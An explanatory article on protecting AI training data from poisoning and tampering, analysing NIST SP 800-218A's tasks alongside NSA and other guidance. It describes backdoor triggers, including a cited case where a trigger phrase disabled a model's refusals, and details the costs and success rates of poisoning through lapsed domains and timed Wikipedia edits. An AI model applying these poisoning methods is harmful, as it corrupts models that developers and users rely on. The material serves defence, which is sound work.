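# Securing AI training data against poisoning and tampering: NIST SP 800-218A and the practice it extends

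## How training data shapes a model, and how it can be corrupted

Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns its behaviour. Engineers write the procedure by which a model learns, but the rules it follows emerge as that procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to fit the examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the model. Governments have begun to treat this as a distinct security problem. *AI Data Security* (2025) is guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cyber agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

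Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when an attack misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. NIST's advice to developers is in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a separate document numbered SP 800-218A that adapts an older framework for secure software to AI model development.

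### From web page to training text

A language model's training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens to make good use of the computing power spent on training it. No developer can commission that much writing, so most of it comes from the web.

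If someone publishes a page of advice on pruning apple trees, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of what it finds, will eventually fetch it. Many developers rely on the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that Common Crawl's crawler saved 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts between 7 and 20 August. No earlier crawl had visited about 0.7 billion of the addresses, roughly a third, so the archive has no earlier copies of those pages for comparison.

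The saved copy includes menus, cookie notices and formatting code, so the developer first has to extract the readable text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which covers a model with a pretraining corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a typical sequence. The developers strip out boilerplate, block web addresses on known malicious domains, keep only documents that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese, and run a second classifier that looks for sensitive content. They then remove duplicates and filter what remains with two language models they fine-tuned to recognise good text.

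*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a training corpus drawn from 104 Common Crawl archives, which yielded 252.6 billion documents before the first quality rules were applied. At one document a second, a person would need about 8,000 years to look at them all. The team discarded pages with heavy internal repetition or common spam phrases, then removed exact copies and near-copies. From each cluster of duplicates, they kept the version with the latest crawl date. This is a reasonable way to keep a corpus fresh, but it also means that a slightly altered page can replace its earlier, cleaner version.

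These filters screen pages for language, quality and obvious abuse, but they do not establish who wrote the pruning page or why. If the page is fluent and its domain has no bad record, false advice passes as easily as sound advice.

The developer then combines the remaining web text with other sources, such as code and scientific papers, in chosen proportions. Web text made up most of the Olmo 3 corpus. The proportions matter for security because developers often repeat small, valued sources several times, so a document in one of them influences the model more than a document from the open web. Training on this mixture adjusts the model's parameters. The pruning page has a slight effect spread over many parameters, so nobody can later delete it from the model like a row from a database.

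### People, users and other models

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns that model into a product, using far less data. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the steps of post-training with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. People write ideal answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People also compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

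Much of this material comes from contractors hired to write and compare answers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may deliberately recruit many participants, and any of them could submit corrupted work. Because post-training sets are small, each bad example makes up a larger share of the data than it would in pretraining. Users also supply data through their ratings and conversations. NSA and its partners advise developers to handle user feedback under the same security standards as the original training data.

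Other models can also shape a new one. A developer may have a stronger model write practice examples or grade answers, or may start from another company's pretrained model without seeing its training data. NSA and its partners warn that such a model can pass on behaviour the new developer did not intend. The influence can be indirect. The two filters in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* were versions of Qwen, an existing family of models, so whatever shaped how Qwen rated text also affected which text the new model was trained on.

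### Poisoning at the source and tampering after collection

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning broadly, as an adversary controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The timing of the change matters when choosing defences.

The owner of the pruning site might write harmful advice before the crawler arrives. This is poisoning at the source, and every later copy reproduces the harmful advice. Or the page might be sound, and an intruder or a disgruntled employee might edit the copy on the developer's own servers. This is tampering, an unauthorised change to data that a developer or curator already holds or has listed. Both may damage the model equally, but tampered data once had a good original, and comparing the two can expose the change.

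NSA and its partners say that organisations using third-party data must ensure that it is not compromised when they take it in and that nobody can compromise it afterwards. NIST SP 800-218A also lists poisoning and tampering separately among the things a developer should look for before using data. Access restrictions, monitoring and file fingerprints work against tampering, but they do nothing against a page that was bad from the beginning, which they protect from changes like any other. To guard against such pages, the developer has to choose sources well, screen their contents and test the finished model.

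Some datasets fall between the two. Curators of large image collections often publish a list of web addresses and leave users to download the pictures. If a domain on the list lapses, a stranger can buy it and serve something else from the same address. This is tampering even though the stranger never touches the developer's systems, because the developer receives a different picture from the one the curator saw. If the curator recorded a fingerprint of the original picture, the developer can use it to reject the replacement, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend this check. An open crawl has no curated original to fingerprint, as NSA and its partners concede, so the check can't detect the same substitution there.

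### What attackers want

The crudest aim is to make the model useless. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words that normally appear in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages began to flag legitimate mail as spam, and people switch off a filter that does this often enough.

A more selective attacker changes the model's answers on one subject and leaves it otherwise working. The taxonomy's term for this is targeted poisoning. For example, a gardening assistant might give good advice on everything except one company's fungicide, which it wrongly describes as harmless.

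The third aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack, published in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The resulting classifier assigned that class to any image bearing the patch. Other researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a language model the trigger can be a word or phrase, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a trigger phrase disabled a model's refusals for any request. The attacker must be able to corrupt the training data and later put the trigger in the finished model's input, which for a public chatbot only requires typing it.

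In language models, a targeted attack can be hard to distinguish from a backdoor, since the fungicide's name is both a subject and a sort of trigger. The trigger's rarity helps to tell them apart, because NIST's definition of a trojan, a near-synonym for backdoor, requires a trigger that is rare in normal operation. Gardeners do ask about fungicides, so somebody may notice the slanted answer, but nobody would set off a backdoor by accident if its trigger were a meaningless string of syllables.

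Vassilev and colleagues describe three incidents of poisoning outside the laboratory. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft withdrew it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Others submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from new input after release. None of the incidents involved a backdoor in a large language model, a threat for which Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments. They call poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process, but they also cite work showing that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. A training process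 that collects data from the open web is much easier to reach than a closed one.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Developers normally test a model on examples held back from training and measure the share it gets right. Availability poisoning usually lowers that share, but backdoors usually do not. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, contrast label flipping, in which an attacker mislabels training examples and lowers overall performance, with backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean inputs intact.

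The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, *A* the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and *B* its accuracy on inputs with the trigger. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × *B*.

An attacker who picks a rare trigger makes *p* practically zero, so *B* has almost no effect on the result. If a test has 10,000 questions and the trigger turns up by chance in one input in a million, there is about a 99 per cent chance that no question contains it. If one did, and the model got it wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.01 percentage points. The attack success rate, meaning the share of inputs on which the planted behaviour appears once the tester adds the trigger, could still be 100 per cent. But the tester has to know the trigger to measure that rate, and guessing it is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token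 sequences.

Developers often split one dataset into a training part and a test part. If an attacker poisoned the dataset before the split, some test examples contain the trigger and are labeled with the attacker's chosen answer, so the test counts a backdoored model's answers to them as correct. Booth and colleagues recommend protecting test data as carefully as training data, and this is a good reason to do so.

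Training also does not distinguish a trigger from the other regularities in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, showed that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack.

### A file that is authentic, unchanged and harmful

Much of the protection available for training data is cryptographic. As an example of how far that protection extends, suppose a consultant writes a file of 1,000 programming questions with answers and deliberately recommends an insecure setting in forty of the answers.

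She runs the file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. She then adds a digital signature, computed from the fingerprint and a private key that only she holds. Anyone with her public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. She also attaches a provenance record of where the contents came from and what she did to them.

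A developer downloads the file and recomputes the hash, which matches. The signature is valid and the provenance record is accurate. The developer trains a model on the file, and the model begins to recommend the insecure setting.

No control failed in this example. It shows the difference between three questions that are easy to confuse: who made the data, whether it has changed, and whether it is safe to learn from. The hash helps answer only the second, and only if the developer has a trustworthy copy of the hash, because an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. A signature solves that problem and also helps answer the first question, provided the public key really is the consultant's. Provenance gives more detail on the first question and adds a history of authorised changes. A provenance record is a claim that somebody wrote down,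 so NSA and its partners want developers to keep such records in a signed ledger that allows additions but no alterations. Much of the web has no such record, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that provenance is not always known.

None of these tools helps answer the third question. NSA and its partners acknowledge that content credentials, a form of signed provenance for media files, cannot by themselves show whether content is true. It is just as common for untraceable content to be sound. An anonymous page on pruning that has been reformatted many times, for example, may be good to learn from.

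NSA and its partners advise developers to sign a dataset when they take it in. The signature can reveal any later change, but not poison that was already in the dataset. To find that, the developer has to examine the dataset's contents or the trained model's behaviour, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that detecting poisoned samples in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

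## What NIST SP 800-218A asks for, and what standing it has

The advice on training data in SP 800-218A is spread through a table of 48 tasks, most of which began as advice about program code. NIST calls the document a profile. It is based on NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and keeps the framework's order and numbering, which explains several oddities in the advice on data.

### A framework for code

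The SSDF is a set of practices that developers can add to any way of working they already use. NIST circulated a draft in June 2019, published the first version in April 2020 and replaced it with version 1.1 in February 2022. NIST sorts the practices into four groups on its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* (2026).

- **Prepare the Organization (PO).** The company settles its security requirements, trains its staff and secures the machines they work on.
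- **Protect the Software (PS).** It stops unauthorised people from changing the code, and gives customers a way to check that their copy is genuine.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software (PW).** It designs, writes, reviews and tests the program so that few weaknesses remain.
- **Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV).** It looks for weaknesses that survived until release, fixes them and traces their causes.

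A payroll program processes salaries and tax codes without being changed by them. A wrong salary produces a wrong payslip, but the program follows the same rules next month. Protecting the code therefore protects the program's behaviour, and the framework's main practice against tampering, PS.1, covers "all forms of code" and nothing else. A model's behaviour, by contrast, depends largely on its data. Booth and colleagues say this blurs the traditional boundary between a system's code and its data.

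The usual protections for code also depend on someone being able to read it. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), the draft of the framework's next version, suggests that developers trace every change to an individual account and have the code's owner approve other people's changes. A reviewer can read forty changed lines of a payroll program and understand what they do, but nobody can review a web corpus that way.

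In NIST SP 800-218A, Booth and colleagues acknowledge that a model's weights (the trained parameters) do not exist until training ends, and that developers can't fully track everything that went into them. They advise developers to apply secure practices completely where they can and as far as possible elsewhere, and to document the parts they leave uncovered. A buyer may learn more from a list of what a developer could not secure than from a list of what it did.

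NIST SP 800-218A adapts the framework by widening PS.1 from code to "code and data" and adding six tasks that are not in version 1.1. Five of these tasks concern training data, and the sixth protects the model weights.

### How to read the profile's table

NIST SP 800-218A is for three audiences: organisations that develop models (model producers), those that build software on the models (system producers) and those that buy the result (acquirers). All three use the same five-column table.

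The first column gives a practice, such as PW.3, and the second breaks it into tasks, such as PW.3.1. A tag marks each practice or task that SP 800-218A modified or added, and untagged ones are unchanged from SSDF 1.1. The third column gives each task's priority. High means the task is critically important for the security of AI model development compared with other tasks, Medium means it directly supports that security, and Low means it helps but is generally no more important than most other tasks. The fifth column lists related guidance.

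Most of the AI-specific advice is in the fourth column, where a letter shows the strength of each item. R marks a recommendation, which the organisation should follow. C marks a consideration, which it should consider following. N marks a note, which only adds information. Users can cite an item by joining the task code to the item code, so PW.3.1.R1 is the first recommendation under task PW.3.1.

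The letters matter as much as the priorities, because a High task can contain an optional item. PS.1.2, for instance, has High priority, but under it SP 800-218A only suggests that developers *consider* keeping their training data for later reference. Of the 48 tasks, 21 are High, 22 Medium and five Low, so the priorities give a small developer that can't do everything limited help in deciding where to start. SP 800-218A offers the ratings as a starting point from which organisations set their own.

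### The tasks that concern data

The table below lists the ten tasks that matter most for training data. "Data" here means training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data, the four kinds that the profile covers. Developers use aligning data to make a model behave as they want.

| Task | What the developer does | Priority | Relation to SSDF 1.1 | Main items on data or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
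| PW.3.1 | Analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use, and reduce the risks | High | New | R1: verify integrity, and provenance when known. R2: choose suitable methods for analysing and altering data. C1: consider having a person examine the data |
| PW.3.2 | Track the provenance of data when known, and document which data lack it | Medium | New | N1: tracking helps even though nobody can verify every origin |
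| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples in training and testing data | Medium | New | R1: test the samples and put guardrails on their use |
| PS.1.2 | Protect data from unauthorised access and modification | High | New | R1: monitor integrity continuously. C1: consider storing the data securely for future reference |
| PO.5.3 | Monitor software behaviour in development environments for suspicious activity | High | New | R1: include the components that host training datasets. R2: raise an alert when activity passes a risk threshold |
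| PS.3.2 | Collect, protect and share provenance data for the components of each release | Medium | Modified | R1: track the provenance of the model and its components. C1: consider disclosing the provenance of its data |
| PW.4.4 | Verify that acquired components meet the organisation's requirements | High | Unchanged | R1: verify the integrity, provenance and security of acquired models and datasets before use. R2: scan and test acquired models and components |
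| PW.8.2 | Design and run tests, and record the results | High | Unchanged | R2: retest when the model is retrained or gains new data sources |
| RV.2.2 | Plan and carry out responses to vulnerabilities | High | Unchanged | R2: set criteria for withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version |
| RV.3.1 | Find the root causes of vulnerabilities | Medium | Unchanged | N1: reviewing the data afterwards can help |

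PW.3, "Confirm the Integrity of Training, Testing, Fine-Tuning, and Aligning Data Before Use", is the only practice in the profile with no equivalent in SSDF 1.1. It covers more than its title suggests. In security, integrity means only that a file has not changed without authorisation, which was true of the consultant's harmful file. Under PW.3.1 the developer must also check the contents for poisoning, so a team that only compared file fingerprints would satisfy the title but miss the main task.

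SP 800-218A lists eight kinds of method for that search: anomaly detection, bias detection, data cleaning, curation, filtering, sanitisation, fact-checking and noise reduction. It does not match the methods to types of attack or set a threshold for a dataset to pass. A developer that ran a spam filter over its corpus and one that spent months investigating suspicious documents could both report that they had selected and applied appropriate methods. The section on screening covers how well such methods find poison.

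The advice on provenance is less consistent. Verifying provenance (PW.3.1) is rated High, while tracking it (PW.3.2) is rated Medium, but a developer can't verify an origin that nobody recorded, so in practice the Medium task has to come first. PW.3.1.R1 also applies to provenance "when known", whereas PW.4.4.R1, which covers datasets acquired from others, has no such exception. Read literally, PW.4.4.R1 would rule out a web corpus compiled by a third party, because the origin of most of its pages is uncertain. The more workable reading is that the developer verifies who supplied the corpus and that it arrived unchanged, then records under PW.3.2 that the origins of its pages are unknown.

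NIST SP 800-218A gives more specific guidance on storing weights than on storing data. PS.1.3, the task that protects weights, lists encryption, cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, approval by several people and environments cut off from the network. PS.1.2, the equivalent task for data, recommends continuous monitoring without naming a technique. The risk of theft may explain the difference, since a stolen set of weights gives the thief a working model and many training sets are public anyway. But an intruder who wants to change a model's behaviour may find the data an easier target than the weights, and most of the techniques listed for weights would protect data just as well. PO.5.3 partly fills the gap by extending security monitoring to the systems that hold training datasets.

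Outsiders will learn little about a model's training data through PS.3.2. The task tells developers to share provenance information for every component of a release, and SP 800-218A recommends tracking the libraries, frameworks and pipelines behind a model. But it only asks developers to consider disclosing where the data came from. A model producer can consider this, decide against it for commercial reasons and still have followed the profile.

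The testing recommendations show how hard it is to fit models into a framework written for code. SP 800-218A recommends that developers scan every model for backdoors, but it puts this under PW.7, a practice for reviewing "human-readable code", and no one can find a backdoor by reading billions of numbers. PW.8.2 fits models better. Its second recommendation is to retest whenever the developer retrains a model or adds a data source, because new data can change a model's behaviour even when the code stays the same. SP 800-218A leaves the developer to decide what those tests should look for, although an ordinary accuracy test will usually miss a backdoor.

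The response tasks depend on choices that a developer makes much earlier. Suppose a gardening assistant is found, eight months after its release, to disparage one company's fungicide. Under RV.3.1, the developer looks for the cause, and SP 800-218A notes that reviewing the training data can help. If the developer has since overwritten its corpus with a newer crawl, it has nothing to review. Keeping the corpus falls under PS.1.2.C1, the optional item in a High-priority task. Similarly, a developer can return to an earlier version under RV.2.2 only if it kept one, and securely archiving releases falls under PS.3.1, one of the five Low-priority tasks.

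### Whether adversarial samples protect against poisoning

The wording of PW.3.3 describes a defence against evasion rather than poisoning, although the two tasks beside it concern the condition of the training data. Evasion is the term in NIST's taxonomy of attacks for manipulating an input to make a finished model fail in use. An adversarial sample is normally an input of this kind, and the attacker who makes it does not touch the training data.

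An attacker can change a few pixels in a photograph of a blighted leaf so that a program that recognises plant diseases reports the leaf as healthy. To prevent this, the developer adds many similarly altered photographs, correctly labelled, to the training set, and the program learns to disregard small alterations. For a language model, the equivalent would be to train on manipulative prompts paired with proper refusals.

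None of this would help much if someone had poisoned the original pictures so that a small yellow sticker always means "healthy", because a developer who does not know about the sticker has no reason to include it among the altered pictures. If the developer did suspect it, correctly labelled pictures with stickers would help measure and weaken the backdoor. This use is much narrower than the task's position in the table suggests.

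SP 800-218A nevertheless cross-references PW.3.3 to the entries on training data poisoning and the supply chain in a list of leading risks for language-model applications by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Booth and colleagues may have had in mind tests that expose a model or dataset to deliberately hostile material, which can reveal tampering. On the most natural reading, though, PW.3.3 is chiefly a defence against manipulated inputs, and a developer worried about poisoned data should not rely on it in place of PW.3.1.

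The task carries a small risk because it deliberately puts hostile material into the training set. If samples are mislabeled, or samples meant for testing leak into training, the developer may teach the model the very failure the task was meant to prevent. The only recommendation under PW.3.3 addresses this risk by calling for controls on how developers test and use the samples.

### The limits the authors set

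The profile is voluntary for companies. Booth and colleagues state that it is not a checklist, and they expect organisations to adapt or omit items according to risk, cost and feasibility. That flexibility is sensible for a document addressed to both a frontier laboratory and a hospital buying a chatbot. But an organisation that says it follows SP 800-218A tells us very little unless it specifies which tasks it covers and how.

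The SSDF includes implementation examples, which are single sentences that suggest a way to carry out a task. The profile has none for its own additions, which makes this worse. Booth and colleagues said in 2024 that NIST was considering adding a column for them. The recommendations describe what to do, and the examples would describe how. For now, the profile refers readers to the examples in the SSDF, and some of these transfer well. A cryptographic hash, for instance, protects a dataset in the same way as a program file. Having an owner approve every change works for a few thousand hand-written training examples but not for a web crawl.

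SP 800-218A covers data sourcing, training, evaluation and building the model into other software. It excludes deployment, operation and most of data governance, though it does cover the cybersecurity of the data. This boundary is awkward for systems that learn from their users. Microsoft's Tay, for instance, was poisoned while in operation. If a developer collects users' conversations and later fine-tunes a model on them, the fine-tuning is within scope and PW.3 applies to the collected data. The profile does not keep strictly to its own boundary, since RV.1.1 also calls for developers to log and analyse a model's inputs and outputs.

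SP 800-218A limits its scope to cybersecurity risk and names bias, privacy and intellectual property as risks that organisations should manage by other means, yet PW.3.1 includes a search for bias. This has some logic, since an attacker may use poisoned data to slant a model's answers, and the resulting bias could be the first visible sign of the attack.

The title restricts the profile to generative AI and "dual-use foundation models". The glossary defines these foundation models as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A small program for recognising plant diseases is neither. Its developer can still use the data tasks, and probably should, because nothing in PW.3 depends on the model's size.

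### An order revoked, a document still in place

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Section 4.1 required NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST gathered suggestions for this profile at a virtual workshop on 17 January 2024 and published the final version, SP 800-218A, on 26 July.

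President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This ended the instruction under which NIST had written the profile but did not withdraw the profile itself. Booth and colleagues cite a separate legal basis, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes NIST responsible for the federal government's information security guidelines. More than a year after the revocation, a publication list on NIST's website still showed the profile as final, and NIST had issued no later edition.

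In January 2025, NIST stated on its project page that the profile supported Executive Order 14110. The version of the page updated in April 2026 omits that statement but otherwise describes the profile in similar words. The profile's text has not changed since 2024. Its abstract still describes it as supporting the revoked order, and its glossary still uses the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

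The revocation changed little in law for private developers, because the profile was voluntary from the start. But the profile lost the backing of a wider federal programme on AI safety, so companies are under somewhat less pressure to adopt it. Buyers can still write its tasks into contracts, as the section on suppliers' claims discusses.

### The draft of SSDF 1.2

The SSDF, the framework the profile builds on, is also changing. Executive Order 14306, which Trump signed in June 2025, directed NIST to update the SSDF's advice on developing and delivering software securely and reliably. Booth, Ogata and colleagues released the draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

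PO.6 and PS.4 are new practices. Under PO.6, developers should keep improving their security processes as threats and tools change. Under PS.4, they should test updates thoroughly, release them in stages and be able to reverse them. PS.4 addresses a general need in the software industry, but it would suit AI models too. Under RV.2.2 in the profile, a developer should decide when it would return to an earlier model, and under the new PS.4.3 it would also build the mechanism for doing so.

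The draft contains no such application to AI, however. It describes the SSDF as working for any type of software regardless of technology, but does not mention AI models, training data or the profile. PS.1 still covers only code. The draft treats data mainly as something that a program handles, for example when it suggests classifying each type of data the software will interact with. None of the profile's five new data tasks has moved into the main framework, so a developer that adopts version 1.2 alone would have no specific instruction to look for poisoned data.

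The identifier PW.3 also has more than one meaning. In the original SSDF, it was a practice for checking third-party software. Version 1.1 merged that practice into PW.4 and retired the number. SP 800-218A then gave the number to its new practice on data, although its own note on gaps in the numbering explains that NIST did not reuse another retired identifier, PW.4.3. In the draft of version 1.2, PW.3 is still a retired entry that directs readers to PW.4, and PW.3.1 directs them to PO.1.3, which is about telling suppliers what security requirements they must meet. A contract that cites "SSDF PW.3.1" could therefore refer to searching a dataset or to telling suppliers the security requirements, so anyone who cites the data tasks needs to name SP 800-218A as well.

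NIST said in a slide presentation that it aimed to publish the final version 1.2 by 31 March 2026. It seems to have missed that date. Its project page, updated on 13 April 2026, still described version 1.1 as final and did not offer a final version 1.2.

NIST had not announced a revision of the profile either. The project page lists plans to move reference mappings online, show how the SSDF applies to particular ways of organising development, and write a baseline for open-source software, but none of the plans mentions AI. The profile will therefore stay tied to version 1.1 unless NIST decides otherwise, and developers who want to apply the new update practices to a model will have to work out the details themselves.

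### Other government guidance on AI data

*AI Data Security*, a sheet that NSA and its partners published in May 2025, overlaps with the profile but starts from the data and follows it through a system's life, including operation. Its audience includes owners of national security systems, to which NIST's guidelines do not apply without separate approval. The following table pairs each of the sheet's ten practices with the closest task or item in the profile.

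| Practice in the joint agency sheet | Closest match in the profile |
|---|---|
| Source reliable data and track its provenance | PW.3.1, PW.3.2 |
| Verify and maintain integrity in storage and transport | PS.1.2 |
| Use digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions | None for data; PS.2.1 covers signatures for models |
| Use trusted computing infrastructure | PO.5.1, on separating and protecting development environments |
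| Classify data and control access | PS.1.2, with a suggestion on classification in PO.1.2 |
| Encrypt data | None for data; PS.1.3 mentions encryption for weights |
| Store data securely | PS.1.2, PO.5.1 |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | None |
| Delete data securely | None |
| Repeat data security risk assessments | PW.1.1, on modelling risks, including poisoning |

The sheet from NSA and its partners is stronger on protection. It names mechanisms where the profile states outcomes, and it covers encryption and deletion of data, which the profile leaves out. But nine of the sheet's ten practices would do little against a page that was harmful when its owner published it, and the tenth, choosing reliable sources, helps only as far as anyone can judge a source. The sheet discusses methods for detecting malicious data separately from the ten practices. The profile is stronger on what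 comes after collection: examining the contents, retesting the model, withdrawing it and looking for the cause. A developer concerned about both poisoning and tampering has good reason to use the two documents together.

In December 2025, NIST issued a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft is broader than SP 800-218A because it covers the use of AI in cyber defence and resistance to attacks that use AI, as well as the security of AI systems.

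The other project may matter more for federal agencies. Agencies already have to select controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to protect their systems. An overlay is a selection from that catalogue, adjusted for a particular purpose. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, including one for organisations that develop it. If NIST completes them and agencies adopt them, protecting training data would become part of a process that agencies must already follow. SP 800-218A alone has never made it part of that process.

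## Finding where attackers can change the data

PW.1.1, a High-priority task in SP 800-218A, asks developers to model the risks to their software. Booth and colleagues list poisoned training data, supply chain attacks and misconfigured data pipelines among the threats to include, but they leave the method to the developer. One workable method is to trace every route through which someone could change each dataset, then ask who can use that route, what it costs to use, how much data it reaches and which control could block it.

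Fernhill, an invented developer, is building a gardening assistant. It pretrains its model on 260 billion tokens of web text (260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each) from Common Crawl's archives and Wikipedia. It then fine-tunes the model on 52,000 questions and answers bought from a contracting firm. Later it may add photographs so that customers can ask about a diseased leaf.

### Lapsed domains behind published links

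For photographs, Fernhill would probably start from a published list of web addresses and captions. Curators release lists because they can't afford to store hundreds of terabytes of pictures or have no right to distribute them. Here too, an attacker can buy a lapsed domain and replace the pictures.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning because the curator and the developer see different content at the same address. To estimate the cost of such an attack, the researchers looked up every domain in ten collections in 2022 and checked which lapsed names a registrar offered for sale. The table shows seven of the collections.

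| Collection | Released | Entries (millions) | Share on lapsed domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
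| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

In LAION-400M, 0.05 per cent of the collection is about 204,000 pictures. Controlling 0.01 per cent cost no more than $60 a year. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the published list, so must buy addresses whose captions already suit the purpose. This proved a weak obstacle. In their own copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 suitably captioned pictures for each target, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified 60 per cent of the target pictures in the way an attacker would want.

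Older collections have more lapsed domains, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its pictures for under $1,000. The attack reaches only people who download the pictures after the purchase. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each collection, answered every request with a "not found" error and logged the traffic. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

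After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six collections added hashes of the pictures, and the researchers built an optional hash check into the most popular download tool. But three large collections that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes. The curators of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archived their own copies of the pictures so that the collection wouldn't depend on other people's websites, which is easier with public domain pictures.

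Developers still rebuild collections from live links. *Theia* (2026) assembled 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, which its publishers release as a list of addresses. The paper's download program rejects incomplete files and error pages disguised as pictures, and replaces each dead link with another from the list. These checks are designed to catch damage, so a complete, well-formed picture from a domain's new owner would pass them.

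Fernhill can mark this route as closed for now because it trains on text that Common Crawl has already saved. Someone who buys a gardening site's lapsed domain could still put poisoned text there for the next crawl to collect. Fernhill would need to mark the route as open if it added photographs to its training data.

### Edits timed before a Wikipedia snapshot

Anyone can vandalise Wikipedia, but volunteers usually repair the damage within minutes. Developers, however, train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation takes twice a month. If a bad edit is in place when the snapshot program copies an article, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. An attacker can exploit this by making an edit shortly before the article is copied, which Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning. The attack takes effort but no money.

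The attack depends on knowing when the program will reach an article. For English Wikipedia in 2022 the program copied articles in a regular order at a steady pace, and the researchers could predict most copying times to within about half an hour. They made no edits. Instead they combined their prediction errors with 18 months of records on how quickly volunteers reverted changes, about a third of which took more than an hour. Their estimate was an average over all articles:

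share of edits captured = average of [P(edit comes before the copy) × P(nobody reverts it before the copy)].

An early edit gives volunteers time to remove it, while a late one may miss the snapshot. With the best compromise, the result was 6.5 per cent. This figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could rewrite, which is how people often read it. Wikimedia would block anyone who tried to edit on that scale, as the researchers acknowledge. The estimate is cautious because it uses pessimistic assumptions about timing and allows only one attempt per article. If someone tried one article before each of 24 snapshots, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting into at least one would be about 80 per cent.

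In 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Developers working in these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because they have less text from other sources.

Fernhill's exposure is modest by comparison. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067 per cent of documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. At that proportion, Fernhill would have about 174,000 Wikipedia articles, though repeating them during training would increase their influence.

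Only Wikimedia can apply the best controls. Carlini and colleagues estimated that copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5 per cent of them. Wikimedia could also delay each snapshot's release to apply trusted moderators' corrections. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but in May 2025 NSA and its partners still described the snapshots as being taken at known times.

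Fernhill can get part of this protection by comparing two successive snapshots and setting aside passages that volunteers deleted in between. None of these measures would catch an edit so subtle that the volunteers left it in place.

### Comments on other people's pages

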